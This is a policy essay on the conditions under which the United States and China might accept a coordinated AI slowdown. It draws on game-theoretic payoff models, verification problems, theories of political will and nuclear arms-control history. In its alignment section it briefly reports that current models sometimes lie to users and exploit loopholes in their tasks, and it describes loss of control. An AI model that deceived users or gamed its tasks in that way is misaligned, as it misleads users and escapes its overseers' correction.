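# What would bring the United States and China to accept a coordinated slowdown of AI development

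## What a coordinated slowdown would ask of states

In a coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI), two or more states each agree to limit the pace of frontier AI development on condition that the others do too. The United States and China matter most because most of that development happens there, but they have no such agreement. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. The same day, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He pointed to the American lead over China, which he put at a year or more and intends to keep.

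### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Engineers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system does well on the material it is given. A later stage, called post-training, works on particular skills such as coding. All of this requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems.

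A government can in principle restrict the development of more capable AI systems without restricting the deployment of existing ones in the economy or the state, or the reverse. In practice, the same chips can do both, so an inspector who finds a large data centre still has to work out which one it is being used for.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why they think this is hard. Researchers can look at the weights but mostly cannot read from them what the system is aiming at, so nobody can set a goal by hand, or say with certainty how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, against their developers'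 best efforts. The worry is that a far more capable system with the same defects would bring about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do. That worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the word in an official American statement need not mean anything so strong.)

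People who want a slowdown want to gain time, but they disagree by an order of magnitude about how much. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the necessary research may take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence on the present course would likely cause human extinction.

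Scher and colleagues also disagree with Amodei about when a slowdown should start. Amodei thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Against arguments of this kind, Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is much more invasive.

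### How fast development is moving

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He heads one of those companies, and writing code is only part of research, since somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. By September he was making a stronger claim, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

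Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. It becomes recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up the development of the next, which Amodei says is "starting to happen" across the industry. He gave no measurement in that passage, so his claim is best read as testimony from someone who is well placed to know and has a stake in the answer.

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the number of computing operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs nine thousand chips today would need about a thousand in two years. The figure is an average over past years, and they warn that progress is sometimes much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, equivalent to roughly two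 years of average progress. A limit on chips alone therefore becomes less effective over time, because the same chips can produce more capable models every year. An agreement also gets harder to check the longer the parties wait, since smaller and smaller clusters of chips become worth hiding.

### Where the boundaries lie

A coordinated slowdown must limit AI development, and each state's restraint must depend on the other's. Several measures described as slowing down AI meet only one of these conditions.

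A pause stops capability gains for a set time or until a condition is met, and a halt stops them with no planned restart. A coordinated pause or halt is a slowdown taken to its limit. Published proposals use these words loosely. Barnett and Scher favour a "Halt", a global moratorium that would last until the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely. Because that is a condition for restarting, their Halt is a pause of unknown and possibly very long duration. The difference between slowing and stopping matters politically because a person can support the first and oppose the second, as Amodei does. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

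A company's voluntary pause involves no state. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company can reverse that decision at any time.

A state can regulate AI on its own, and this may slow development a good deal. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States. But a national law doesn't bind anyone abroad, and the usual objection is that the rival would keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

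ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions part of that picture. It starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the gap because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's author would add two months. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese developers close about half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If that is right, slower American progress would leave China less to copy, and China would slow as well.

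The same reasoning suggests that restraint would reduce the American lead less than one might expect. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if the relation between compute and progress is regular, giving up half of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. All this rests on thin evidence about how much distillation contributes, as ChinaTalk admits. It also assumes that American companies slow down but do not stop. If they stopped altogether, Chinese companies would presumably still catch up, only later. Even if China slowed down in step, the slowdown would not be coordinated, because Beijing would have promised nothing and could speed up as soon as it found the means.

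Export controls are even further from a coordinated slowdown, because they slow only the rival and are meant to widen a lead. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry objected and warned of countermeasures. A single policy can still combine controls with a slowdown, and Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls in place. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept such coordination while subject to the controls.

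Fear of sabotage might also produce a slowdown. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which each power holds back because the other would wreck a project that got too far ahead. This comes close to the definition of a coordinated slowdown, since each side's restraint depends on the other's conduct, but there is no agreement between them. It works only as long as each side can monitor the other's projects and sabotage them in time, and Barnett and Scher rate its risk of war as high.

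### Two hard cases

If the two governments capped only automated AI research, people could still invent better methods and companies could still buy chips. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describe what such a cap might include. Inspectors would examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents may work on their own, and prevent the agents from starting training runs. Choussat and Khoja treat limits on post-training as a separate, broader step.

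ChinaTalk counts a restriction on automated research as a way of pacing development, which seems right as long as automation determines how fast development goes. If Amodei is correct that automation has been the main source of acceleration since the summer, the cap would slow development without stopping it. But if he is wrong, and companies could get much the same results with more people and more chips, an agreement between the two governments would do little to slow them.

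States would also have to decide how much AI involvement in research to ban. Banning all of it would stop ordinary work, because AI writes most of the code, but companies could get around a ban on "autonomous" research by keeping a human nominally in charge. Amodei's proposals for American law include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. A waiting period is easier to check than a degree of autonomy, though someone would still have to decide what counts as helping.

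A ban on replacing workers with AI, by contrast, fails the test because it restricts deployment, not development. A company barred from selling an AI accountant could still train a better one. ChinaTalk similarly argues that a milder measure, making companies hold finished models back for longer safety tests, is not pacing because capabilities keep growing in the meantime. The ban might slow development indirectly, since lost sales would leave less money for chips, but neither government would have promised the other anything about the pace of development.

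A slowdown could also stop large training runs and much capability research while leaving today's AI in use, as Scher and colleagues propose. That would not help workers who have lost their jobs to existing systems. So a public angry about jobs and a security establishment afraid of superintelligence could both demand that the government "slow AI down" but want almost entirely different measures.

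### Proposals without political will

States would sacrifice a lot by taking part. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own plan, states would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They also grant that governments could use powers to track chips and researchers for authoritarian ends, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of this.

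The preparatory work is fairly far along. Scher and colleagues have drafted the full text of an agreement based on limiting training and tracking chips. Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors from both countries would work inside AI companies with broad access to premises and records. A common objection to verification is that governments would let others monitor their compliance only if the monitoring protected their secrets, and that the technology for this is years away. Choussat and Khoja reply that human inspectors need no new technology, and that foreign spies can steal most of the secrets anyway. Their proposal does avoid the technical problem, but a government would have to want the agreement very badly to let a rival's inspectors read its companies' messages and code.

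A measure has political will behind it when the people who can adopt or block it are ready to accept its drawbacks. Researchers who propose a slowdown say this will is missing. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher found too little consensus or will for a halt and asked governments for a smaller step, an "Off Switch", which is the legal and technical means to stop AI development if they ever decide to. Later that year, Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

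The proposals differ on what would create the political will for a slowdown. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. Choussat and Khoja expect the will to come from events such as waves of unemployment, the spread of weapons of mass destruction or a domestic political shock.

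Scher and colleagues' own paper contains some evidence against the first view. They cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. He plainly understands the danger but still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely and partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. He runs an AI company, so he is an imperfect stand-in for a head of government. But any American president could give his second reason, and further evidence about alignment would not answer it without some assurance about what China would do.

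## When restraint beats racing for a government

A US president who believed every warning about superintelligence might still race if he expected China to race regardless. A coordinated slowdown can last only if each government does better by holding back when the other does too. If a government does better by holding back even when the other races, it would slow down on its own, without needing an agreement.

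### A game between two countries

The numbers in this example are illustrative; only their order and rough proportions matter. A decisive lead in AI is worth 100 to a country, an even race 50, and falling behind 0. Mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country, slightly more than an even race, because both spend less and have more time to work on alignment. If either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both at −200. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worth 100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p. The other entries are calculated the same way.

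| A country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 60 | −200p |
| Racing | 100 − 300p | 50 − 250p |

When p is 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 85 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 37.5 instead of −10 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 37.5 each, although each would get 60 if both held back.

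Once p exceeds about 13 percent, 100 − 300p drops below 60. Each country then prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but still prefers to race if the other races. This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue similarly in *Against racing to AGI* that if China is not planning to build AGI quickly, no one else urgently needs to race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the example, their conclusion holds only above 13 percent. Below that, a decisive lead is tempting enough to race for even if the rival does not race.

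Racing is the better reply to a rival that races at any p below 1. Catastrophe is equally likely either way, so a country that holds back only gives up its share of the prize if all goes well. A worse catastrophe would not change this. It would only lower the value of p above which restraint is the better reply to restraint, from 13 percent to about 2 percent if the catastrophe left both countries at −2,000. Part of Amodei's case against a pause resembles this argument for answering racing with racing.

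In an assurance game, each government also has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. When p is 20 percent, holding back gains a government 20 compared with racing if its rival also holds back, and loses it 40 if its rival races. The government would therefore have to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. When p is 30 percent, it needs to be only about 41 percent sure.

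### A cost that falls only on the country that races

Now suppose that racing also causes domestic harm D, such as strikes, riots or lost elections, but only in a country that races. With p at 5 percent, racing against a restrained rival yields 85 − D, so restraint is better once D exceeds 25. Against a racing rival, racing yields 37.5 − D and restraint yields −10, so restraint is better once D exceeds 47.5.

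| Probability of catastrophe (p) | D needed to answer restraint with restraint | D needed to answer racing with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 50 |
| 5% | 25 | 47.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 45 |
| 15% | none | 42.5 |
| 30% | none | 35 |

Moderate domestic harm from AI has the same effect as fear of a shared danger. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side still needs to know what the other will do. Severe domestic harm can make restraint a government's better choice even if the other side races, which shared danger cannot do in this game. For example, serious unrest over AI in the United States would give Washington a reason to slow down whatever Beijing did.

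The other country would not necessarily slow down too. Suppose D is 50 in the United States and zero in China, with p at 5 percent. The United States then holds back while China races, leaving the United States with −10 and China with 85. But if Beijing thinks p is 15 percent, racing against a restrained United States is worth only 55 to it, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. So unrest in one country and fear in the other could produce mutual restraint with very little trust on either side.

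All this assumes that slowing development, and only that, removes D. Anger over jobs lost to existing systems would mostly remain after a slowdown. The country would bear that part of D whether it raced or not, so that part drops out of the comparison, just as the shared catastrophe does. If slowing down removed only two-fifths of D, the thresholds at p = 5 percent would rise from 25 and 47.5 to 62.5 and about 119. A government might also find a less burdensome way to calm the public, such as compensating workers or restricting deployment. D would then count for no more than the burden of the least burdensome remedy, however large the unrest.

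### When one country's restraint lowers the risk

The example also assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If two were twice as dangerous, a country could reduce the risk by holding back alone, and fear of that risk could be reason enough to do so. With the other numbers unchanged, it would be reason enough once the risk from a single racing country reached about 17 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. In the model, a country that wins by racing brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and one that wins while pausing brings none. In one of the paper's four "worlds", pausing is the better choice for each country whatever the other does.

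In their formulas, whether a government does better by pausing depends on how much it fears a catastrophe relative to how much it values winning. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, pausing is the better response to a rival's pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only once the ratio reaches about 8.9. With twice as much technological uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that racing would lead to a win.

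The ratio at which a country should pause, even if its rival keeps racing, also depends on which country is ahead. If the leader would win an equal contest 73 percent of the time, it should pause once the ratio reaches about 4.3, while the laggard should pause only at about 13.4. On these assumptions, China would be harder to persuade than the United States, at least for as long as it is behind.

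The result depends on a broad definition of a pause, under which a pausing country can still be the first to build superintelligence. Such a country is more like a very careful developer than one that has stopped. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new safety institutes. These show that governments take an interest in the danger, but setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

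The value of that lead is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a lead is worth less and falling behind is less harmful. Suppose a lead is worth 75 instead of 100, and falling behind 25 instead of 0. The risk at which restraint becomes the better reply to restraint then falls from 13 percent to about 5.5 percent. If the risk p is 5 percent, a domestic penalty for racing of barely more than 1 would make restraint the better reply to restraint, and a penalty of about 24 would make it the better reply to racing. But in the same collection Karl Mueller, who writes on deterrence, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about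 the technology, so Fearon's argument would change their choices only if they believed it.

### RAND's model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents a similar game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risks. They choose once, at the same time, with the same information and the same view of the stakes. One country builds AGI first and receives A, while the other adopts it later and receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, the two countries each lose c.

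Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared cost, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than c, the game is what RAND calls a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as the assurance game above. For example, with A at 100, B at 0 and x at 0.2, c would have to exceed 30 for restraint to be stable. If the rival is already accelerating, c doesn't affect the choice, because both countries incur it either way.

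Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that rest on a common understanding of the risks. Their model gives the condition under which this is true, but they do not estimate A, B, x or c, so it does not show whether the condition holds today. Their cooperative outcome is also much less demanding than a coordinated slowdown, because both countries keep developing AGI at the baseline pace and one of them gets it.

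In a second version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn interim returns on less advanced AI. Cooperation can then survive a larger first-mover advantage if interim returns are higher at the baseline pace. Suppose that accelerating is still worth 30 but the shared cost is only 10, which leaves a net temptation of 20. For cooperation to hold, interim returns at the baseline pace have to be about 2.2 higher per round than under acceleration if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, and 20 higher if it is 50 percent.

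In the model, domestic unrest would make an accelerated pace less beneficial in the period before AGI is reached, so it would do less to restrain a government that thought AGI was very close. In discussing the limits of their model, Abraham and colleagues similarly suggest that minor accidents might cause a public backlash that stalls development and reduces the first-mover advantage.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that RAND's countries choose before the race has begun. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and each country compares deploying AGI first with coming second. Both suffer equally if the winner's AGI is misaligned, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose deployment costs 10, alignment has an 80 percent chance of success, the loser gets nothing and each country loses 200 in a disaster. A country would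 then prefer deploying to coming second once AGI is worth more than 12.5 to it, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the 62.5 threshold to 112.5 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

Under nuclear deterrence, as Tan points out, a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, but refraining from building AGI doesn't protect a country from AGI built by others.

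This is the right-hand column of the first table, in which the rival races. Tan leaves out what both countries would get by waiting together, so the model cannot show that mutual restraint would be unstable. It does show how hard it is to get from racing to restraint by fear alone. If each side believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, a worse potential disaster even gives each a stronger reason to deploy first. Tan's two remedies are liability that falls only on the country that deploys, which would work much as D does, and a promise to share the prize.

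### Relative gains and the room for a deal

The values so far assume that each government cares only about its own result, but governments also care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with a rival. Suppose a government subtracts half of whatever its rival gets, except after a catastrophe, when there is little left to compare. The value of mutual restraint then falls from 60 to 30, while a decisive lead is still worth 100 because the rival gets nothing. The risk of catastrophe needed to make restraint the better response to a rival's restraint rises from 13 percent to 23 percent. If the government subtracts all of its rival's gain, the risk needed rises to 33 percent. Hostility between Washington and Beijing can therefore offset much of the effect of their shared fear of catastrophe.

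States that worry about relative gains can still reach agreements. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), states negotiate limits on weapons to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely, and policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims together. The Nixon administration did so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But when a government seeks an advantage, it and its rival will each try to limit whatever the other does best.

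The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal. At p = 5 percent, two racing countries can expect 37.5 each, while mutual restraint gives them 120 to divide. Any division that gives both sides more than 37.5 is inside the range, so the range is 45 points wide. If p rises to 10 percent, racing is worth 25 each and the range widens to 70. If p stayed at 5 percent but racing brought each country a domestic loss of 20, the range would widen to 85. A trigger can therefore create room for a deal by making racing worse, even if restraint becomes no more attractive.

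An even split does not always leave both countries better off than racing. If the leading country expected 65 from a race and the laggard expected 10, the leader would reject an even 60 each, although a split of 80 to 40 would leave both better off. This explains the dispute over how a deal between the United States and China would divide the gains.

### Why states resist inspection

A deal inside the bargaining range can still fail because of cheating. At p = 5 percent, a country that raced in secret while its rival kept the agreement would get 85. If the rival found out in time and joined the race, the cheater would get 37.5. Keeping the agreement becomes the better choice once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 53 percent. At p = 10 percent, a 22 percent chance is enough, so more frightened governments could accept weaker inspections. Detection may also have to improve over time.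 *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that becomes harder to sustain as compute grows.

Arms control agreements are rare, even though letting in enough inspectors might seem to solve the problem. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts only about 225 since 1713, which makes them somewhat more common than wars between states.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute that rarity to what inspectors learn while looking for violations. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If openness reduces the inspected state's security only a little, some level of inspection meets both requirements. If it reduces security a lot, even the least openness that would catch cheating is more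 than the inspected state can safely allow, and no deal will work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, the two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its theory on cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its secrecy then helped convince the world that it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weak, while Britain feared that they would expose its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

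The conflict is worst when inspectors have to visit many places, when what they are looking for resembles civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept nearby. AI seems to meet the last two conditions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology complicate agreements to limit its military uses. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that civilian and military AI are nearly indistinguishable, and that checking an agreement would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using them. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's conventional forces.

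The argument applies better to a ban on military AI than to a slowdown. A limit on frontier development covers civilian and military systems alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart, though they would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Large training runs also need large data centres, which are easier to find than software. But inspections could still expose secrets, and the risk grows if the agreement requires inspectors to examine researchers' work.

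The security risk of inspections depends on what the rival already knows. If Choussat and Khoja are right that foreign spies can steal most of the secrets, the risk would be small because inspectors would add little to the rival's knowledge. But a government that came to believe this might try to stop the leaks before it admitted inspectors.

Confidence can also change without inspections. Vaynman argues that political upheaval can help by making a rival harder to predict. A government that was sure its rival would cheat may become unsure, and then a closely monitored deal is worth the risk. In 1987 President Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Moscow had noticed Reagan's falling popularity after Iran–Contra and his party's losses in the midterm elections. That December the two sides signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles,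 and Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped. In the worked example, a 50 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to justify restraint once p exceeds about 26 percent.

### What a trigger can change

An event or a change of belief can make a government readier to accept a slowdown in four ways:

- It can raise the perceived danger, which makes restraint a better reply to restraint but does little against a rival that is expected to race.
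- It can raise the domestic cost of racing. If the cost is large enough, and slowing development would remove it, a government may hold back alone.
- It can lower the value of winning, for instance by persuading leaders that a lead would be brief or that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser.
- It can raise confidence in the other side, through better monitoring or through signs that the rival has its own reasons to stop.

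## How a shock turns into political will

Even if a shock makes a slowdown in a government's interest, it will happen only if someone proposes it and everyone with the power to block it accepts it.

### What political will is

In *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010), the term means committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. The definition has four requirements. The supporters have to include everyone whose approval the measure needs, with no one who could block it choosing to do so. They have to understand the problem in roughly the same way and have it on their formal agenda. Their commitment has to be strong enough to survive pressure. And they have to agree on a remedy that could work, which includes having the means to carry it out.

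Political will exists for particular policies rather than for AI in general. Washington has a good deal of it for export controls on chips and very little for a joint slowdown. A president's private conviction doesn't amount to political will. Post and colleagues would count one person's preference only in a dictatorship, and they point out that even most undemocratic governments need several powerful actors to approve a major change, or at least acquiesce.

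Public concern is how many people worry about an issue, and salience is how high they rank it when they vote. A voter can be very worried about superintelligence and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Even a salient issue may not get policymakers' attention. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research by Schiff which found that Congress followed public attention to AI on social media when the discussion was about economic effects, but not when it was about ethics. If that still holds, anger about jobs would get Congress's attention more easily than fear of misaligned systems. But ethics is only a rough proxy for alignment, and Schiff studied what Congress paid attention to, not what it enacted.

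Elite agreement, in which experts and officials share a view of the problem, can also exist without political will. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of climate change, where scientists largely agree but governments still find it hard to act. It rates AI as worse on both counts, with no consensus and even less willingness to act together. Agreement has grown among people who build the technology. According to Choussat and Khoja, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. But neither the employees nor the companies can commit the United States to anything, and they asked only for the tools, not for a slowdown.

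Some political scientists distrust the idea of political will. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, argues that what people call a lack of political will is usually a collective action problem. The objection is fair for a coordinated slowdown, which can fail for lack of trust even if both governments want it. Each government therefore has to be willing to accept the drawbacks of slowing down if the other does too, and has to believe that the other will.

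### Kingdon's windows and Birkland's disasters

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how issues reach a government's agenda. As Signé summarises it, three "streams" run largely independently of one another. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. In the third, the political climate changes with elections, lobbying and the public mood. A measure gets its chance when the three streams meet in a brief "policy window". A crisis may open the window, or a persistent advocate, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, may bring the streams together.

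An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a new policy. Later researchers distinguish an agenda window, when a problem is matched with a proposal, from a decision window, when party numbers, bargaining and vetoes determine whether the proposal becomes policy. Proposals are more likely to succeed if they are technically feasible and affordable and organised opposition is weak.

Kingdon was writing about a single government. A coordinated slowdown needs policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each government were open to a deal one year in five, independently of the other, both would be open in the same year only one year in 25. A shock that frightens both at once would make that overlap much more likely.

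Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, made Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event" precise enough to test. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to an identifiable place or group. Under his definition, the public and policymakers also learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance whether one will have any political effect.

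Many shocks produce almost no political will. Most disasters bring a burst of bad press, but single events tend not to change policy. Change more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did break a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on a bitterly contested issue, each side uses the event to promote its own version of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) similarly found that after a disaster some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. AI has well-organised groups of both kinds.

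### Four steps from shock to decision

A shock leads to a decision only if officials and the public pay attention to it and attribute the harm to a cause. Somebody then has to propose a remedy that fits the cause, and a coalition that can enact it has to form. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, one shock in 16 would lead to a decision.

The incidents of 2026 already drew attention to AI, but getting people to agree on the cause of a shock is harder. Suppose that AI agents shut down part of a country's power grid. People who blamed a careless developer would want liability, and those who blamed the utility's poor security would want better defences. Those who blamed a foreign government would have an argument for building stronger AI at home, and faster. Only people who blamed the fact that nobody can reliably control systems this capable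 would have reason to support a slowdown, and even then only if they thought the next generation would be harder to control.

Even an enormous shock can therefore push policy the wrong way. The effect depends heavily on which explanation is already circulating when the shock comes, because officials have little time to develop a new one.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made the danger and its cause clear, and the first steps towards an agreement soon followed. By December Stalin had accepted a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

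A plan for controlling the atomic bomb was ready within a year of its first use. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. In March 1946, a group of experts working for the State Department produced a detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It proposed an international authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery in the world and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Remarkably, the plan became the basis of official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, the new international institutions of the time and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it.

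The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. The Security Council veto would not apply to atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment. A survey of Soviet resources would come first, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to give up both at the start. Moscow's counterproposal was just as one-sided, since it required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months when only the United States had any. In the vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

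Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than one sufficient cause. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also worried little about an arms race because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium it needed. By mid-1946, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

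*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records a common criticism of comparisons between AI and the bomb, that the world responded to Hiroshima with a unity it lacks on AI. The history above suggests that these critics overrate the unity of 1945. Almost everyone agreed that the bomb was dangerous, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on who should give something up first.

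### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nine months later they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, remembered President Kennedy after the crisis as "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

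Nine months was fast, but diplomats had already been preparing for years. The reference publisher EBSCO recounts that President Eisenhower resisted a test ban in his first term but supported one in his second, after a scientific adviser persuaded his administration that it could detect violations. The United States and the Soviet Union also observed a moratorium on testing during the early talks. Negotiators had met 353 times before the Soviet Union walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*.

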